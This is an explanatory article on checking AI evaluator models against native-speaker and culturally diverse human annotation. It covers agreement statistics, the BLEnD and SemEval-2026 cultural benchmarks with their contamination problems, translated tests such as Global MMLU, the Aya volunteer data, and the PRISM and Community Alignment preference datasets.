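# Native-speaker and culturally diverse human annotation as a check on AI evaluators

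## AI judges, and why people from outside might check them

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text and then writes text. An AI judge is a large language model that scores, ranks or finds faults in the output of a language model, often one much like itself. Companies and researchers use AI judges to compare chatbots and check their answers, first in English and now in dozens of other languages. A native-speaker check compares a judge's verdicts with the work of people who grew up with the language and have usually lived at least half their lives in the place concerned. Such a check can be useful because the judge and the model it evaluates have learned from much the same text, and both may get things wrong that the text leaves out. People who have lived in the place may know those things from experience.

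### What a judge sees and returns

An AI judge is a language model plus a prompt. The prompt contains instructions, the user's request and the response being judged, and often a rubric (a list of the qualities that count) or a reference answer (one that people supplied in advance for comparison). The model then writes a verdict in a fixed format that software can read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical scoring prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert evaluator and asks for step-by-step reasoning, then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

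Scoring one response at a time takes relatively few judgments, but it tends to miss small differences between good responses. The alternative is to show the judge two responses and ask which is better. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. The order of the two responses can also sway the verdict, so researchers usually ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only if the judge picks the same response both times.

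A judge can also list the errors in a longer text with a reason for each, which a single score such as 7 out of 10 would not show. *JuICE* (2026) is a dataset that marks cultural and linguistic errors this way in long AI-written responses. In one example, a story set in Bangladesh puts a character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story, set in Indonesia, describes jasmine as a pleasant city smell, though Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. Neither story states a false fact. Researchers call such errors "thick" because they lie in connotation, fit or missing context, as opposed to "thin" errors, which a reader could look up.

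Any AI judge can use only its prompt and what it learned in training. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. Once it also saw the passages, one of which gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot, it flagged the reply. On a larger benchmark, three judges scored barely above chance without the source text (balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587, where 0.5 is chance) and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. For a question about what families in Dhaka eat in the morning, there is often no document to provide, so the judge relies on whatever its training text contained.

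A reference answer from local people can fill that gap, but judges mark down correct answers that the reference omits, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out. A judge may also override the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to science questions with plausible wrong ones and told judges to mark against whatever reference they saw. GPT-4o's accuracy at this fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. The newer model largely followed the instruction, but an older or smaller judge may reject true local answers that look wrong to it.

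### Why judges spread, and what "80% agreement" means

Human ratings are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. They took six models' answers to 80 questions and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which of two answers was better. When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The often-repeated claim that AI judges agree with people over 80% of the time comes from this result. With ties counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, against 33% for guessing. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, and it took a fraction of the effort.

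That result stands, but Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) stress in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* that it covers English questions. In the 2023 experiment, when voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its verdict, and in 34% of cases the voters were willing to change theirs. GPT-4 may have caught real mistakes, or it may just have been persuasive. A human check meant to be independent should therefore collect the person's verdict before showing them the AI's.

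Percentage agreement has a further problem, which an invented example makes plain. Suppose an AI judge and a native speaker each mark the same 100 responses pass or fail:

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 72 | 15 | 87 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

They agree on 72 + 8 = 80 responses. That sounds respectable until one notices that a judge which passed everything, unread, would agree with this human 77 times. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of AI judges with human raters,

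$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own pass rate. Here $P_e = 0.87 \times 0.77 + 0.13 \times 0.23 \approx 0.70$, so kappa is about (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.33. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The human raters in *Judge's Verdict* averaged 0.80 with one another.

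Kappa treats the two raters alike. To measure how well the judge finds errors, we can treat the human's 23 fails as the real errors. The judge flagged 13 responses, of which 8 were real errors, so its precision is 0.62. It caught 8 of the 23, so its recall is 0.35. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.44 here and stays low if either is low. A judge with 80% agreement can therefore miss nearly two-thirds of the responses a native speaker would reject.

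F1 also depends on what counts as a hit, so the same judge can have two correct F1 scores. Counting correct passes as hits, instead of correct fails, the same table gives a precision of 72/87, a recall of 72/77 and an F1 of 0.88.

### The argument, step by step

The case for bringing in people from outside runs like this:

1. The judge and the model under test learned from overlapping text.
2. That text is thin on some languages, and thin on everyday life almost everywhere.
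3. A gap in the text can lead one model into an error and leave the other unable to notice it.
4. A person who has lived in the place learned about it from other sources, and so may notice.

Overlap in training data is easy to document when the data is public. Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies a large part of the public web, lists training datasets that Google, Meta, Hugging Face and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi each built from its crawls, though they filtered the pages differently. The leading commercial developers mostly keep their training data private, so for their models the overlap is an inference, though a safe one. A developer may also train one model on text that another wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge related to the model that wrote the text may then favour the trained model's familiar style and wording. This inflates scores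 even when the judge has no gaps in its knowledge.

Estimates of English's share of the web vary too much to rely on. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put it at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts it at about 20% of web pages. It is clearer that some languages have very little text online. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, and some languages have fewer than 10,000 of them, or under five per million. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 model configurations on riddles by native speakers from dozens of communities. Pooled accuracy fell from 37.0% in the languages with the most pages to 12.7% in those with the fewest. Page counts do not fully explain the drop, since Swahili was among the hardest languages despite having a middling count.

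Everyday life is a separate gap. In *BLEnD*, a set of questions about daily habits in 16 countries and regions, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that sources such as Wikipedia seldom record what people eat at a birthday or keep in the back yard. This seems plausible, because people rarely write down what everyone around them already knows.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) states that a GPT-based judge may give high marks to a GPT-written clinical text because neither model can recognise the error in it. This inference from a shared gap to a missed error needs scrutiny, because recognising a mistake and avoiding it are different tasks. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 approved wrong answers to elementary maths problems that it solved correctly when asked separately, so it failed as a judge despite having the relevant knowledge.

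Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had eleven models judge other models' answers, then compared their performance on questions they could and could not answer themselves. On a hard multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 405B scored an F1 of 0.89 on questions it could answer and 0.33 on those it could not, with correct passes counted as hits. Much of the difference came from the answers being judged. The judges tended to pass answers, so they did well on correct ones and badly on wrong ones, whether or not they could solve the question. With answer correctness held fixed, the correlation between solving and judging stayed below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset and never reached 0.5. None of these tests concerned local customs, where a judge has less chance of reasoning its way to the answer. Still, the link between solving and judging looks like a moderate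 tendency rather than a rule. Some of the errors a native speaker catches will come from the judge's leniency, which a stricter prompt might fix more cheaply.

Adding more AI judges is another cheap remedy. Panels of varied models reduce some biases, but *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* notes that averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share. Models from different developers do share errors; the two judges in *CulturalRiddles* had about two-thirds of their errors in common.

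### What the argument assumes about people

The argument depends on human knowledge coming from outside the web, which is only partly true. Of 76 riddle writers who answered a survey by Nguyen and colleagues, 97% had drawn on their own knowledge and experience, but 68% had also used online sources and 39.5% had used AI to brainstorm. People's knowledge probably becomes less independent of these sources as they rely more on chatbots.

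It also needs people to make different mistakes from the models. People make mistakes when they tire or skim, and they may misjudge a text in a dialect they do not know, a problem that Doğruöz and colleagues raise. *JuICE* had two AI judges mark every response alongside two native speakers, partly to catch what the people missed. In the invented table above, some of the 15 responses that only the human marked as failing may have been fine.

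Then there is the question of which people. "Native speaker" tends to cover three qualifications that come apart:

- *Speaking the language* is enough to spot a clumsy sentence or the wrong level of politeness. It says little about a country one has never lived in. Korean is the language of both Koreas, yet Myung and colleagues found GPT-4 almost 32 percentage points less accurate on North Korean daily life than on South Korean.
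- *Knowing the place* takes residence. *BLEnD* and *JuICE* therefore both looked for native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country, though the North Korean annotators (the people who supplied the answers) did not fully meet the condition. Nguyen and colleagues tied each riddle to a language in a country, such as Spanish in Peru, because neither alone picks out a culture, and let writers identify themselves as members.
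- *Representing a population* takes a sample, which these projects do not have. *BLEnD* collected five answers per question by default, and *CulturalRiddles* had one or two writers for most communities. Five residents can show that a custom exists. They cannot show how common it is, or whether the next village does the same.

The same AI judge can look well validated or worthless depending on which people it is compared with, even on an English dataset that has nothing to do with culture. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with three experts and five crowdworkers who had all rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Any one crowdworker's ratings predicted the rest of the group's well (about 0.62), so the crowdworkers were not rating at random. The experts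 predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so the low correlation was not due to a weak judge. The groups differed in procedure as well as skill, because the experts had seen one another's scores before a second round, and Narayanan does not claim to know which difference was responsible. Readers who want to use a figure for agreement "with native speakers" therefore need to know who the speakers were, where they had lived, and how the researchers found them.

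## Questions and answers written from daily life

Researchers can find gaps in an AI judge's knowledge by asking residents about ordinary life and keeping their replies as reference answers. Myung and colleagues built *BLEnD* this way. In 2026 a contest reused their questions in more places, and some very odd scores showed how quickly a public set of answers can stop measuring knowledge.

### How residents' answers become an answer key

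Myung and colleagues first had at least two native speakers per place write 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. They told the speakers not to write yes-or-no questions or stereotyped ones, such as who looks after the children at home. They then dropped duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country. This left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?"

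The researchers put each place's name into the same 500 question templates, and native speakers translated the questions into the local language. The 16 places cover 13 languages because some places share a language. Everywhere except the US and the UK has both a local-language and an English version, which brings the total to 15,000 short-answer questions. Using the same templates everywhere makes the places comparable, but the test mostly misses customs that exist in only one country.

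One of the templates is about the street food that people like to eat. The annotators answered from their own experience, in their own language, without a search engine or a chatbot. Each could name up to three foods or choose "I don't know", in which case the researchers discarded the reply and asked someone else. They stopped once they had five valid replies, or once more than five people had said they did not know. One or two people from each country then removed replies that misread the question, grouped different wordings of the same thing (such as "go to bed" and "sleep") and counted the votes. These are some of the answers with the most votes:

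| Place | Street foods and votes |
|---|---|
| Mexico | tacos 5, quesadillas 3, tamales 2 |
| Azerbaijan | doner kebab 5 |
| South Korea | stir-fried rice cakes 4, fish-shaped pastries 1 |
| Ethiopia | chips 4, *qollo* (roasted grain) 2 |
| United Kingdom | kebabs 2, burgers 2, fish and chips 2 |

The method is good at finding answers like the Ethiopian one. Someone who knew the country only from travel writing would probably have named something more traditional than chips.

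No food in the British row has a majority, and five other people might have produced a different list. Across the whole dataset, the most popular answer to a question got 3.16 votes out of five on average, from 2.78 in Northern Nigeria to 3.50 in South Korea. Two people who name different foods may both be right, but this means that many questions have several good answers and that five people will not think of all of them. Each question also drew about one "I don't know" from residents on average, and nearly two in Northern Nigeria, most often about sports and holidays.

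To score a model, software reduces the words in its response and in the residents' answers to their basic forms, then looks for a match. If $A_q$ is the set of answers that residents gave to question $q$, and $y_q$ is the model's response, then

$$s_q = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_q \text{ contains any answer in } A_q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad S = \frac{100}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} s_q$$

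where $Q$ is the set of questions and $S$ is the score for one place. The votes drop out of this formula. An answer that one person gave counts as much as one that all five gave, so a model gets full marks for saying that British people like kebabs. The rule would also reward a model for reciting a long list of foods, so it matters that the prompts ask for a single answer. Myung and colleagues leave out questions that three or more annotators could not answer.

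In the multiple-choice version, the local answer with the most votes is the correct option, and the wrong options are popular answers from other countries. A question about South Korea might offer stir-fried rice cakes, tacos, doner kebab and *panipuri*, a favourite in Assam. The researchers dropped questions on which no two annotators agreed. The short-answer key came from people, but GPT-4 helped produce the multiple-choice questions. It checked whether each wrong option meant the same as a local answer and made up extra options where there were too few.

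### What models got wrong in 2024

Myung and colleagues tested 16 models. On short-answer questions asked in each place's own language, the models averaged 79.22% for the United States, 69.08% for Spain, 50.78% for Iran, 21.18% for Northern Nigeria and 12.18% for Ethiopia. These averages include some small models, but even GPT-4, the best of the 16, scored 57 percentage points lower for its worst place than for its best.

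A low score in Amharic can come from poor knowledge of Ethiopia or from poor Amharic. The English versions of the questions help to separate the two. Models generally did better in the local language than in English for languages with a lot of text, such as Spanish or Chinese, and worse for languages with little, such as Amharic, Azerbaijani or Sundanese. Weak language skills therefore explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the models also did worse on these places when the questions were in English.

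A model's origin made some difference too. Qwen1.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored highest on China, and HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, beat GPT-4 on North Korea. A regional model might therefore be worth trying as a judge for a single country, although models that answer questions better don't always judge answers better.

The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. People who sorted GPT-4's errors by type marked nearly half of those about Ethiopia as stereotypes. GPT-4 often answered questions about food in West Java with *seblak*, a famous dish from the region, whatever the question. For Azerbaijan, it invented a basketball player and sometimes replied in Turkish. About 18% of the North Korean answers that people reviewed used words that only South Koreans use.

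A judge could easily catch some of these errors, for example by looking up the basketball player. *Seblak* is harder to catch because it is a real dish from West Java. A judge that had learned the same association might well accept it, whereas a resident would notice that it does not answer the question.

### Near-perfect scores in the 2026 contest

SemEval is a yearly series of contests in which research teams build systems for the same language task. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that extended *BLEnD* to 33 pairs of language and place, including Irish in Ireland, Basque in the Basque Country and Tamil in Sri Lanka. The organisers translated the old questions or changed the country's name in them, and at least five local speakers per place supplied new answers. Teams could enter any system but could not train it on the *BLEnD* data. Sixty-two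 teams made final submissions.

The top-ranked short-answer team, king001, scored between 93.6% and 100% on every old set, whose answers had been on the web since 2024. On the new sets it averaged 59.5%. Scores near 100% would look suspicious even without the drop, because a system can get them only by matching the answer lists of five particular people on nearly every question, even where the five disagreed. Another resident of the same place probably could not do that.

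The new sets might simply be harder. The organisers' own baseline makes this unlikely. They gave GPT-4.1 the questions with a plain instruction and nothing to look up, and it also averaged 59.5% on the new sets. On 15 of the old language versions, its scores average about 60%. The two systems compare like this in six places (all figures are percentages):

| Place | Answers public since 2024? | king001, local language | king001, English | GPT-4.1, local language | GPT-4.1, English |
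|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | yes | 97.8 | 97.8 | 35.4 | 42.2 |
| Assam | yes | 99.2 | 99.2 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Greece | yes | 99.8 | 99.8 | 69.4 | 64.2 |
| Egypt | no | 60.4 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| Morocco | no | 32.0 | 47.8 | 31.2 | 43.4 |
| Japan | no | 68.2 | 56.2 | 66.4 | 54.0 |

Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect contamination, meaning that test answers reached a system before the test. They think it plausible that the developers of GPT-5 and Gemini trained those models on the public *BLEnD* data. king001 could also have found the answers in its database, which it searched for passages about the region to give GPT-5.2 along with the question. The organisers do not report what the database held, so it could have included the public answers or web pages that copied them.

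The table gives some reason to favour the database explanation. On the old sets king001's scores are the same in both languages, while on the new ones they differ by up to 16 points. Models usually answer better in one language than in another, as GPT-4.1's scores show, but a system that retrieves a stored answer and its translation would do equally well in both. Another team, qinchihongye, had almost the same scores as king001 on the old sets, most of them identical to the decimal, and 58.3% on the new ones. Systems that drew on the same stored answers could easily match this closely, whereas systems that relied on what their models had memorised probably would not.

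Still, the organisers may be right about the models as well. They report a perfect score on the old Chinese set from LocuPrompt, a team that chose the best model for each place and, as they describe it, used no database. The multiple-choice results point the same way. A team called uir-cis-7 prompted a reasoning model, again with no database, and scored 98.2% on the old sets against 87.9% for GPT-4.1. On the new sets it was at most about two points ahead. A newer model might just know more about the world, but then it should have had an advantage everywhere. It beat GPT-4.1 by over 20 points on Ethiopia, where the answers were public, and not at all on Morocco, where they were not. My best guess would be

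 that both happened: king001's system found the old answers in its database, and some newer models had also learned part of the key in training.

The difference matters when checking an AI judge, because a leaky database affects only the system that uses it, while a model that has memorised the answer key will also mark those questions the way a resident would. It will look like an excellent judge of Ethiopian life until someone tests it on a question outside the key. New answers were enough to expose the problem here, even though most of the questions were old ones with the country's name changed.

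### Why the same model scores 41% and 91%

GPT-4.1's scores varied widely with the language and format of the questions. For Ireland, it scored 41.0% when it answered in Irish, 60.0% when it answered in English and 91.1% when it chose between four options in English. The corresponding figures for Morocco were 31.2%, 43.4% and 84.9%. The best team, GUIR, averaged 94.8% on the new multiple-choice sets.

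Multiple choice is easier because guessing alone gives 25% and because it leaves out questions with no typical answer. The wrong options also come from other countries, so a model can often rule them out without knowing much about the place. Someone who has never been to South Korea, for example, can see that tacos are probably not the answer. A score of 85% therefore does not mean that a model knows 85% of what a Moroccan knows about daily life.

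The short-answer scores have the opposite fault, because the software sometimes rejects good answers. According to Ousidhoum and colleagues, the GUIR team had people mark one system's Persian answers, and they scored it 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer did. Persian words take many forms, and the software failed to match some of them with the residents' wording. The figure comes from one system in one language and may not carry over to others, but it is large compared with the gaps the test is supposed to measure. The original *BLEnD* used different software to process words in different languages, and the tools for Hausa or Sundanese are unlikely to be as good as those for English. Some of the apparent ignorance in the smaller languages may therefore be due to bad matching.

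The organisers chose not to measure similarity of meaning, because answers can be close in meaning and still differ in a way that matters locally. They give the example of a croissant for breakfast as opposed to cake or bread. A language model might judge whether two answers mean the same thing better than a crude similarity score does, but it could only tell which differences matter if it had the local knowledge that the test is meant to check. A person can settle such cases, at least for a sample of the answers.

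### What translated tests lose

Collecting answers in dozens of places is slow, so many developers instead translate an English test, often MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined what such a test measures once translated. For the study, 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, and marked those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect.

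By majority vote, 28% of the questions needed regional or cultural knowledge. Of those that needed knowledge of a region, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Of those that needed knowledge of a culture, 86.5% were about Western culture and 1.1% about African cultures. The subject called Moral Scenarios is an extreme case, because its instructions tell the reader to apply the moral standards of the United States. A perfect Yoruba translation would test whether a model knows American moral standards and can read about them in Yoruba, but it would reveal very little about whether the model understands life in Nigeria.

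This can affect which model looks best. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample and then on each part of it. The rankings changed an average of 3.4 times per language on the questions that need no cultural knowledge and 5.7 times on the culturally sensitive ones. Some of that difference is probably noise, since smaller samples give less stable rankings and there are only about 800 culturally sensitive questions, compared with more than 2,000 of the others. The rankings also don't show which model would do best on questions about Nigerian or Peruvian culture, because the test has hardly any.

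Translation can also make a question unanswerable. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which of two words, "bleak" or "weary", is a species of fish. The bleak is a small river fish, but translation software turned the two words into the Spanish for "discouraged" and "tired". This left the question with no right answer, so a judge's scores for the responses would be meaningless.

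Native speakers can correct errors like this. In *Global MMLU*, professionals corrected the versions in 14 languages, 11 more versions come from volunteers, and 16 are machine translations. Better wording does not change what the questions are about, though. The SemEval organisers also translated their questions, but they asked residents for new answers. That is a much better use of native speakers if the aim is to learn about a place, and it still avoids writing every question from scratch.

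### Aya, and how much of it people wrote

The Aya project asked volunteers around the world to write examples for training language models. Each example pairs a prompt, such as a question or request, with a suitable response. Aya's two main parts contain very different kinds of evidence.

The Aya Dataset has 204,114 prompt-response pairs in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of them from scratch. The rest are edited versions of existing pairs, most of which other volunteers had written. The Aya Collection has 513 million items in 114 languages, or about 2,500 for every pair in the Dataset. Nearly all of it comes from two shortcuts:

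- *Templates.* A fluent speaker writes a sentence with blanks, and software fills the blanks from an existing dataset. One person's sentence can turn into thousands of items.
- *Machine translation.* A translation model converted 19 existing datasets into 101 languages.

This may be a sensible way to get training data for a language that has little, but it is poor evidence of what its speakers know or prefer, because they never saw most of the items. Only the Dataset is direct evidence of that, and the pairs in it that people wrote from scratch are the most useful.

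Even the Dataset had fewer contributors than it seems. Singh and colleagues describe 2,997 "collaborators" in 119 countries, but this is the number who registered on the website. They also report an average of 24.75 annotators per language, which makes about 1,600 over 65 languages. Some people worked in more than one language, so the number who contributed to the published data must be lower still. The work was also very uneven, with 14,597 pairs in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. In 12 languages, five people or fewer wrote everything. Zulu and Sindhi each depended on a single volunteer, so a judge that agrees with the Zulu examples is agreeing with only one person.

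The volunteers were fluent speakers, but not all were native. Of the 130 who wrote in English, 95 did so as a second language. Fluency in a language also did not mean that they came from a particular place. Singh and colleagues warn that the French examples might cover the history and food of France but leave out Québec, Togo and Senegal.

Still, the hand-written pairs seem better than the alternatives. Volunteers gave a thumbs up or down to samples from each source, and they approved about 81% of the original Aya pairs and about 50% of those from xP3, an older collection made with templates. The comparison somewhat favors Aya, because volunteers were rating their own community's work and tended to prefer longer examples, which the project had encouraged people to write. But the gap is large, and these biases probably don't explain all of it.

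Some of the content would also be hard to get any other way. The Telugu volunteers included as many *Sathakams* as they could find. *Sathakams* are a traditional form of poetry that children learn at school and that chatbots handled badly. Several contributors wrote their examples with their grandparents.

The most useful part of Aya for checking a judge is probably a test set of 1,750 examples, 250 in each of seven languages, including Telugu, Turkish and Yoruba. The prompts call for open-ended responses, which *BLEnD* cannot assess. But each prompt comes with one volunteer's response and no votes, so the set does not show which other responses people would accept. Someone would still have to collect new responses from models and have native speakers mark them.

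### Testing a judge against local answers

These projects all tested how well models answer questions, not how well they judge answers. A good score on *BLEnD* therefore does not show that a model is a good judge, but it would be easy to turn the same material into a test for judges.

Suppose the judge is given a question about street food in South Korea and a short reply, but not the residents' answers. It should pass "stir-fried rice cakes", which four of the five residents named, and fail "tacos". Repeating this over many questions gives two error rates, which are how often the judge rejects answers that residents give and how often it accepts answers that they reject.

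The second rate should be read with some caution, because the residents' list may omit good answers. The SemEval multiple-choice questions are less prone to this problem. Native speakers flagged any question with more than one correct answer, so a resident has checked that each wrong option is wrong.

Those options are also too easy because they come from other countries. A judge could reject tacos as an answer about Seoul and still accept *seblak* as the answer to every question about food in West Java. A harder test would use mistakes that models actually make, like the ones that people sorted for Myung and colleagues. These tend to be plausible and to contain something true about the place, so a judge might miss them.

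Even a good test of this kind would cover only part of a judge's work. A reply of one or two words has almost no tone, so it cannot show whether the judge would notice that a letter in Korean is too familiar for its reader. It also cannot show whether the judge would notice a coffee shop in a Bangladeshi story where a tea stall belongs. In a long text, the judge has to spot such problems unprompted. Myung and colleagues say that their short answers are a poor basis for evaluating long responses.

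Values are a further problem, and the method deliberately leaves out some questions about them. Writers had to avoid the question of who should look after the children because it invites stereotypes. People in the same country also disagree about the answer. Counting votes works for street food, where the aim is to find out what people eat. But if three out of five residents think that childcare is a mother's job, that does not mean a judge should mark the other view as an error.

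## Preference ratings from people in many countries

When a question has no right answer, such as who should look after the children, researchers can still show people several responses to the same message and record which one they prefer or how they rate them. Developers use these ratings to train reward models, whose scores are meant to predict what people will like. Researchers can also compare the ratings with an AI judge's verdicts. Two large datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, link each rating to the person who gave it, so researchers can check whose preferences a judge matches. A mismatch is harder to interpret than a wrong answer to a factual question about street food, because it may reflect a difference in preference rather than a mistake.

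### How PRISM collected its ratings

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. In November and December 2023, each of them went through the same steps:

1. They filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave, partly in their own words.
2. They held six conversations with AI models. Two could be about anything, two were about something that mattered to them, and two were about something that people in their community or country disagree on.
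3. They opened each conversation with a message of their own, and up to four models responded. They rated each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores.
4. They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, and rated two new responses from it at every turn.
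5. They explained what they had liked and what was missing.

This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a profile. The models were told to keep responses within 50 words so that people would not just reward the longest one.

A slider records how strongly someone feels, which a choice between two responses cannot, but the ratings are noisy because one person's 70 may be another's 50. Coverage of the 75 countries is also thin outside the US and the UK. About 300 people came from each of those two, in samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, which leaves about 900 for 33 other national samples, or 27 each on average. Researchers can use PRISM to compare regions, but hardly to compare individual countries.

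### What people asked, and which models they liked

A model could look bad in one region just because people there ask it harder questions, so Kirk and colleagues first checked who raises which topics. Software sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics. Background had some influence on topic. Older people asked about elections and travel more than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Of the links between background and topic that the researchers tested, 11% were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

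People from very different backgrounds often asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" Even on near-identical questions like this one, people preferred different responses, so differences in topic do not explain all of the variation in preferences.

To rank the models, the researchers counted how often people rated each model above each of the others. They then imagined someone hopping between models, who moves from model $i$ to model $j$ more often the more often people prefer $j$. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of that hop, the long-run share of time spent at each model satisfies

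$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i P_{ij}$$

and $\pi_j$ is the model's score. Under this rule a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one.

The models' ranking changed with the participants and the subject of conversation. Meta's Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the US. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of this variation is probably chance. In random samples of 100 people, the top ten models scored nearly the same, and when models are that close, a small change in scores can move one of them several places. I would trust the general finding that rankings vary more than I would trust any specific change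 in rank.

This ranking is too old to use for choosing a model today, because all 21 models date from 2023. The preferences behind it seem less outdated. In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026, *PRISM-X*) invited the participants to return, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, took part. The share who used AI models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

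### Whose ratings decide

A developer who gives everyone the same model has to decide whose ratings count. The PRISM study simulated that decision with its US and UK samples. Each simulation drew a group of people at random, chose the model with the group's highest average rating, and measured how well that model suited the whole sample or part of it. The groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, and some groups of 100 included only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

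Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the US, all-male groups also did worse than mixed ones. For any target average rating, a mixed group was at least as likely to pick a model that reached it.

The all-white groups' picks suited the US sample as a whole better than those of representative groups of the same size, but they suited non-white people worse. White people make up most of the sample, so their gain outweighed the others' loss in the average, and an evaluator who looked only at the average would have chosen an all-white group.

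No single model would have been the top choice of most people in the US sample. The most popular model had a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others picked at random, compared with 25% for a model of average popularity. Its chance could only be lower against all 20 rivals at once. An AI judge that correctly identified the most popular model and always picked it would therefore still disagree with more than half of these people.

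### People can only choose from what models offer

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that preference data, even in PRISM, routinely hides differences between people because the responses they choose from are too similar. For example, two people might each tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, one wanting a response that draws on their faith and the other a secular one. If all four responses on the screen are secular, both people will pick a secular response, and their preferences will look the same in the data.

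The researchers began by surveying 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. They prepared 60 everyday requests and, for most of them, responses that differ on one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. For each of these requests, people chose from a response at each end of the scale, a balanced response and an ordinary response from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model.

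A secular or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0. Averaging these scores gave each person a position on each scale. Most people in every country were near the middle, but a substantial share fell towards each of the four corners.

The researchers then had 21 models respond to the same requests, and a GPT-4o judge compared each response with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards both secular and self-expression values. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

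The models' English scores matched only 41% of human preference scores. This doesn't mean that people would like 41% of the responses. To get the figure, the researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. There are several reasons to treat it as a rough estimate:

- Each person saw only 20 requests. Someone who picked at random would also get a score near the middle, give or take, so part of the human spread is probably noise.
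- The main analysis leaves out the times when people chose the ordinary Llama response, which are the times when they were happy with what a model offers by default.
- The judge was 80–91% accurate on the prepared responses, depending on the language and scale. Those were meant to be clear examples. On 120 pairs of real PRISM responses it was 86% accurate on one scale and 78% on the other.

Random errors by the judge would blur the models' positions but would be unlikely to push nearly all of them into the same corner. A consistent bias in the judge could do that, so it helps that people had labelled some of the items. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) warn more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the estimated similarity between models can almost disappear when the analyst picks a different baseline.

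A more direct measure is how often the options people see include a traditional response. Developers usually produce these options by running a model several times with some randomness, which is called temperature sampling. Averaged across the models, only 15% of sets of four such responses included at least one traditional response, and 30% included at least one survival-oriented response.

Running the model more often is a slow way to fix this. If each response has the same independent chance $p$ of being traditional, then a set of $n$ includes at least one with probability

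$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A figure of 15% for $n = 4$ implies that $p$ is about 4%. Reaching 60% would then take about 23 responses, and more if some requests almost never produce a traditional response.

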